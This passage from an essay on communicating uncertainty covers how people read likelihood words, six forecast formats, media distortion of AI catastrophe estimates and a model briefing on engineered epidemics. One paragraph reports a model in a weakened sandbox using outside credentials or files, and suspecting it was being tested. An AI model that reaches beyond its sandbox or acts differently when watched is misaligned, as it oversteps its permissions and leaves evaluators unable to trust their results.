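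These experiments concerned present or past facts, and the widest range covered only a factor of 13. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, extended the work to COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, and a follow-up found similarly small effects for forecasts. These results are encouraging, but people might still find a forecast that spans three orders of magnitude useless.

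### What people read into "unlikely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, defines likelihood words by probability. "Very likely" means above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant, respondents tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported that 27% of people understood the phrases correctly when they saw only words, and 40% when they also saw the numbers in brackets.

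Budescu (2016) suggested also letting IPCC authors give a narrower range when the evidence supports one, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

Numbers need to be in the same sentence as the probability phrases they define. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) describes an experiment in which 924 people read phrases that US intelligence agencies use. Their interpretations matched the official meanings 66% of the time when the numbers were in the sentence, compared with 32% when they had no numbers. Putting the numbers in a separate table or a pop-up barely helped.

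People can describe the same probability differently depending on the setting. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes an experiment in which people heard that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. They tended to call this "somewhat unlikely" if the destination was Calcutta and "quite unlikely" if it was Honolulu. Other research has found that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A risk register that uses "unlikely" for both fraud and human extinction may therefore suggest two different probabilities.

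*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* compared "unlikely" with "a small possibility" in more recent experiments with 4,150 people in Britain. People took both to mean a probability of about 20%. But in one experiment, 48% thought a scientist who called something "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When people had to name a rise in sea level that was "unlikely", 60% chose one that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11% for "a small possibility". Giving the probability as 10–33% avoided the impression of disagreement as well as "a small possibility" did.

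There is less evidence about officials. The best-known example comes from Sherman Kent, who oversaw intelligence estimates at the CIA. In 1951 his office warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65%, but a senior State Department official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. This is an anecdote about a handful of people, but they wrote and read such reports for a living.

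Research on how people respond to information about AI risk has barely begun. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, which included a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, so these numbers don't represent the public, and the survey did not compare different ways of stating the risk. Still, the result suggests that a single briefing might shift the estimate of a minister who is new to the subject by a similar amount.

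### One forecast in six formats

The earlier example forecast of harm from AI misuse had a median of 10 deaths a year, a 90% interval of 0.05 to 2,000 and a mean of about 1,800. Here is that forecast in six formats.

| Format | What the policymaker reads | What the policymaker may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 10 deaths a year | Believes the figure is reliable, though another analyst could have reported the mean of 1,800 |
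| Range | 0.05 to 2,000 deaths a year | Treats every value as equally likely, or remembers only 2,000 |
| Range with a central estimate | About 10 deaths a year (90% interval 0.05 to 2,000) | Forgets the 5% chance of more than 2,000 |
| Likelihood word with a confidence rating | More than 100 deaths is unlikely (low confidence) | Thinks low confidence makes the deaths even less likely |
| Scenarios | One death if defences hold, 10,000 if they fail | Thinks the two are equally likely, or that nothing else can happen |
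| Reasonable worst case | Prepare for 2,000 deaths | Takes 2,000 as the forecast |

The economist Charles Manski calls the habit of giving a single figure on weak evidence "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office's 2010 forecast that health-care reform would reduce the deficit by $138 billion over ten years. The forecast gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would respond. Manski argues that analysts can always get a precise answer by making strong enough assumptions, but that stronger assumptions make the answer less credible. Analysts who make different assumptions then produce conflicting figures, which he calls "dueling certitudes". The essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* shows how easily this can happen, since the same survey answers gave a 1.6% or an 18.7% chance of catastrophe depending on the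 averaging method.

Policymakers need to see the whole range to know whether their decision depends on where in it the true figure lies. People who defend single figures usually say that policymakers want them, and President Lyndon Johnson supposedly told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle." A budget does need one number in the end, and a single figure does no harm if the decision would be the same across the whole range.

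The IPCC's confidence rating reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. This is valuable because a 2% estimate based on thousands of past cases deserves more trust than one based on a guess. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes some consensus among risk researchers that probabilities should come with such a judgement. The drawback is that readers have to distinguish the confidence scale from the likelihood scale. "Unlikely, with low confidence" means that the true probability could be much higher or lower than "unlikely" suggests.

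Scenarios help people imagine how events might unfold and test plans against them. But scenarios usually come without probabilities, as the vCJD range of 2000 did, so a vivid one can seem more likely than it is.

British emergency planners use a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of an event once highly unlikely variations are excluded. It is a sensible basis for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but a poor forecast. In July 2009 the government's reasonable worst case for swine flu was 65,000 deaths in Britain. It cut the figure to 19,000 in September and 1,000 in October, and the pandemic killed 457 people. As a prediction, the first figure would have been more than 100 times too high. To use this method for AI, planners would have to decide whether the most extreme outcomes are too unlikely to include, and experts disagree about that.

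In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests separately reporting the evidence for a catastrophe, the evidence against it and the remaining ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6 and your ignorance is 3/6. If you had to name one probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

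An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, with no ignorance. Or they might mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker should know which the expert means, because more research is worth much more in the second case. But the expert then has to make up three numbers instead of one, and a government deciding on an expensive precaution still needs a probability to compare with its cost. Lohn's simplest suggestion, and the most practical, is to ask experts how strong the evidence is that a disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

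### How an upper bound becomes a forecast

Once an estimate is public, other people shorten it. Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reported in 2001 that one group of epidemiologists had "estimated the death toll closer to 136,000". That figure was the top of the group's range and had no probability attached.

Journalists can also make too much of a fall in the upper bound. When it dropped to 7,000 further cases in 2003, CBS News ran the headline "Mad Cow Menace? Never Mind". The headline turned out to be right, but the estimate did not justify it, because the new bound was still more than 50 times the number of people who had died in Britain by then. The article itself was more careful, and quoted a researcher who tracked the disease as saying that it would be "premature" to conclude that the epidemic was in permanent decline.

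Coverage of the 2026 Delphi study shows several other ways to distort an estimate. The panel's highest average was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if no new precautions were taken. Financial losses, as well as deaths, could count as a catastrophe.

The researchers' own institutions were the first to simplify the findings. The University of Queensland's press release *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) announced "at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes". This figure follows from the panel's averages, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of a catastrophe from any single risk. But the release left out the experts' sharp disagreement and a footnote in which Saeri and colleagues explain that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

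According to the same footnote, 10% is not an objective threshold. Yet Saeri and colleagues conclude that most risk-governance frameworks would treat a risk that high as unacceptable, and MIT Sloan headed part of its summary "Catastrophic risks from AI are far above standard tolerability thresholds". Readers of that heading could easily think someone had measured the risk.

News reports then presented the estimate in different ways:

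- Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the experts "aren't hedging", though they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. It put that chance at 12% for dangerous capabilities, which is the panel's estimate with new precautions. MIT News quoted the figure with that condition in brackets.
- Three days later, Axios began another article with a "one-in-five chance" of harm that "could kill millions". Readers learned only further down that $100 billion in losses would also count.
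- International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) continued its headline with "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". This turned an average probability into a share of scientists, and a catastrophe into the mere existence of a capability.
- CFO Dive reported "10% odds" of catastrophic harm from rogue or weaponised AI, about half the panel's estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The 10% was only a level that 18 of the 24 risks had passed.

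Not all of these versions made the risk sound worse. A reader who noticed only the numbers in the two Axios articles might have thought the experts had nearly doubled their estimate in three days.

A single person's estimate can spread just as widely. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) covered an article that a safety researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, had posted on X. The headline made clear that the warning came from one researcher, but not how unusual the number was. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert in the LEAP survey earlier that year put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 1%.

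### What governments hear about AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent assessment for governments and the work of more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries. It uses several of the formats above. It presents four scenarios for AI's capabilities in 2030, from stagnation to faster progress, along with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its executive summary describes harms in words and gives no probability of a catastrophe.

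They write, for example, that several developers added safeguards in 2025 after the companies "could not exclude the possibility" that their models might help novices make weapons. This tells a minister that the evidence hasn't ruled out the danger, but not how much evidence there is for it. The sentence would be true whether the chance were 0.1% or 30%.

The wording has strengths, though. Bengio and colleagues separate risks with strong evidence, such as cyberattacks, from those that rest mostly on theory and laboratory studies, and they identify what researchers still need to find out. They also warn that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had already praised this openness in their earlier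 work.

Press coverage could also be more cautious as a result. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* opened with the "high degree of uncertainty" about AI's development and risks. The executive summary contained no alarming percentage to put in a headline. "Could not exclude" is also much harder to turn into reassurance than "remote", which the Southwood working party used about BSE in 1989. But officials who set budgets need some idea of scale. Adding the LEAP experts' medians for 2050 (1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid) would help, as long as the range of individual answers came with them.

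Companies' own ratings can be even less informative. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In the tests behind that rating, the model was placed in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a computer environment meant to contain it) and used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are more specific than "low", but nobody can convert them into a chance of serious harm in ordinary use.

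The word "low" leaves readers to supply their own number. In one experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, people who read that "the likelihood is low" put the probability at about 18% on average. They were judging climate events such as floods, so they might read the word differently in a report on AI. But a company's safety team might use "low" for a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, and a policymaker could read it as 18%, a risk that a government could hardly accept.

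Anthropic also said that the model suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. That warning is about the strength of the evidence, so it should appear next to the rating. Companies may avoid numbers because they can't justify an exact one, but a rough upper bound would be enough. A regulator would learn much more from "below 1% a year, in our judgement, with weak evidence" than from "low", and could compare two companies' ratings.

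### A briefing on engineered epidemics

The sentence "AI will cause 12,000 extra deaths a year from bioterrorism" uses a number from *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* but leaves out the model's assumption that AI enables many more people to make a dangerous virus. It also doesn't show that most years would have no bioterrorism epidemic.

The briefing below starts instead from the survey by Parry and colleagues about epidemics in 2028. It uses the bioterrorism model's average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and a value of $10 million for each death prevented. The costs and effects of the two precautions are made up.

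> Forecasters put the chance that people will cause a major epidemic in 2028 at about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. "Major" means more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, whether or not AI played a part. Before a recent laboratory trial, the middle half of their estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. There will most likely be no such epidemic in 2028, but if one would kill 1.4 million people, these probabilities correspond to an average of 2,800 deaths a year, with a range of 70 to 14,000. The forecasters probably disagree mainly about how many people would attempt an attack and how well defences would work. The death toll comes from a model of lone attackers, which leaves out organised groups and governments. The figures also exclude smaller epidemics. Screening DNA orders for $50 million a year would be worth the cost across this whole range if it halved the risk. A $10 billion measure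 with the same effect would be worthwhile only if the chance of an epidemic is above about 1 in 700. The forecasters disagree about whether it is, so this estimate cannot settle whether to fund that measure. If a quarter of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks in a new trial, the forecasters would raise their estimate to about 1 in 140, or to about 1 in 80 if half did. The department will revise this briefing by 30 June 2027, or within a month of new trial results.

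The briefing gives the main estimate both as a percentage and as odds, because the format can change how likely an event seems. It uses the forecasters' range from before the trial because they saw one another's answers before giving their later estimates.

The claim about the main source of disagreement is an inference, qualified with "probably" because nobody asked the forecasters how much of their uncertainty came from each source. Even a large rise in novices' success would move the forecasters' median far less than the gap between their estimates, so most of that gap must come from something else.

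We can find out which decisions depend on the estimate by calculating the probability at which each precaution pays for itself. If an epidemic would kill 1.4 million people, halving its risk saves an expected 700,000 lives, worth $7 trillion, multiplied by the probability of the epidemic. A precaution therefore pays for itself when that probability is above its cost divided by $7 trillion, which is about 1 in 140,000 for the cheap precaution and 1 in 700 for the expensive one. If screening removed only 1% of the risk, its threshold would rise to about 1 in 2,800, which is inside the forecasters' range, so the department should check how much of the risk screening removes before relying on the result.

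A minister might repeat only one sentence of the briefing in public, so the people writing it should draft that sentence themselves and include the range: "Forecasters put the chance of a major human-caused epidemic in 2028 at about 1 in 500, but their estimates commonly range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, and screening DNA orders looks worthwhile at either end of that range."
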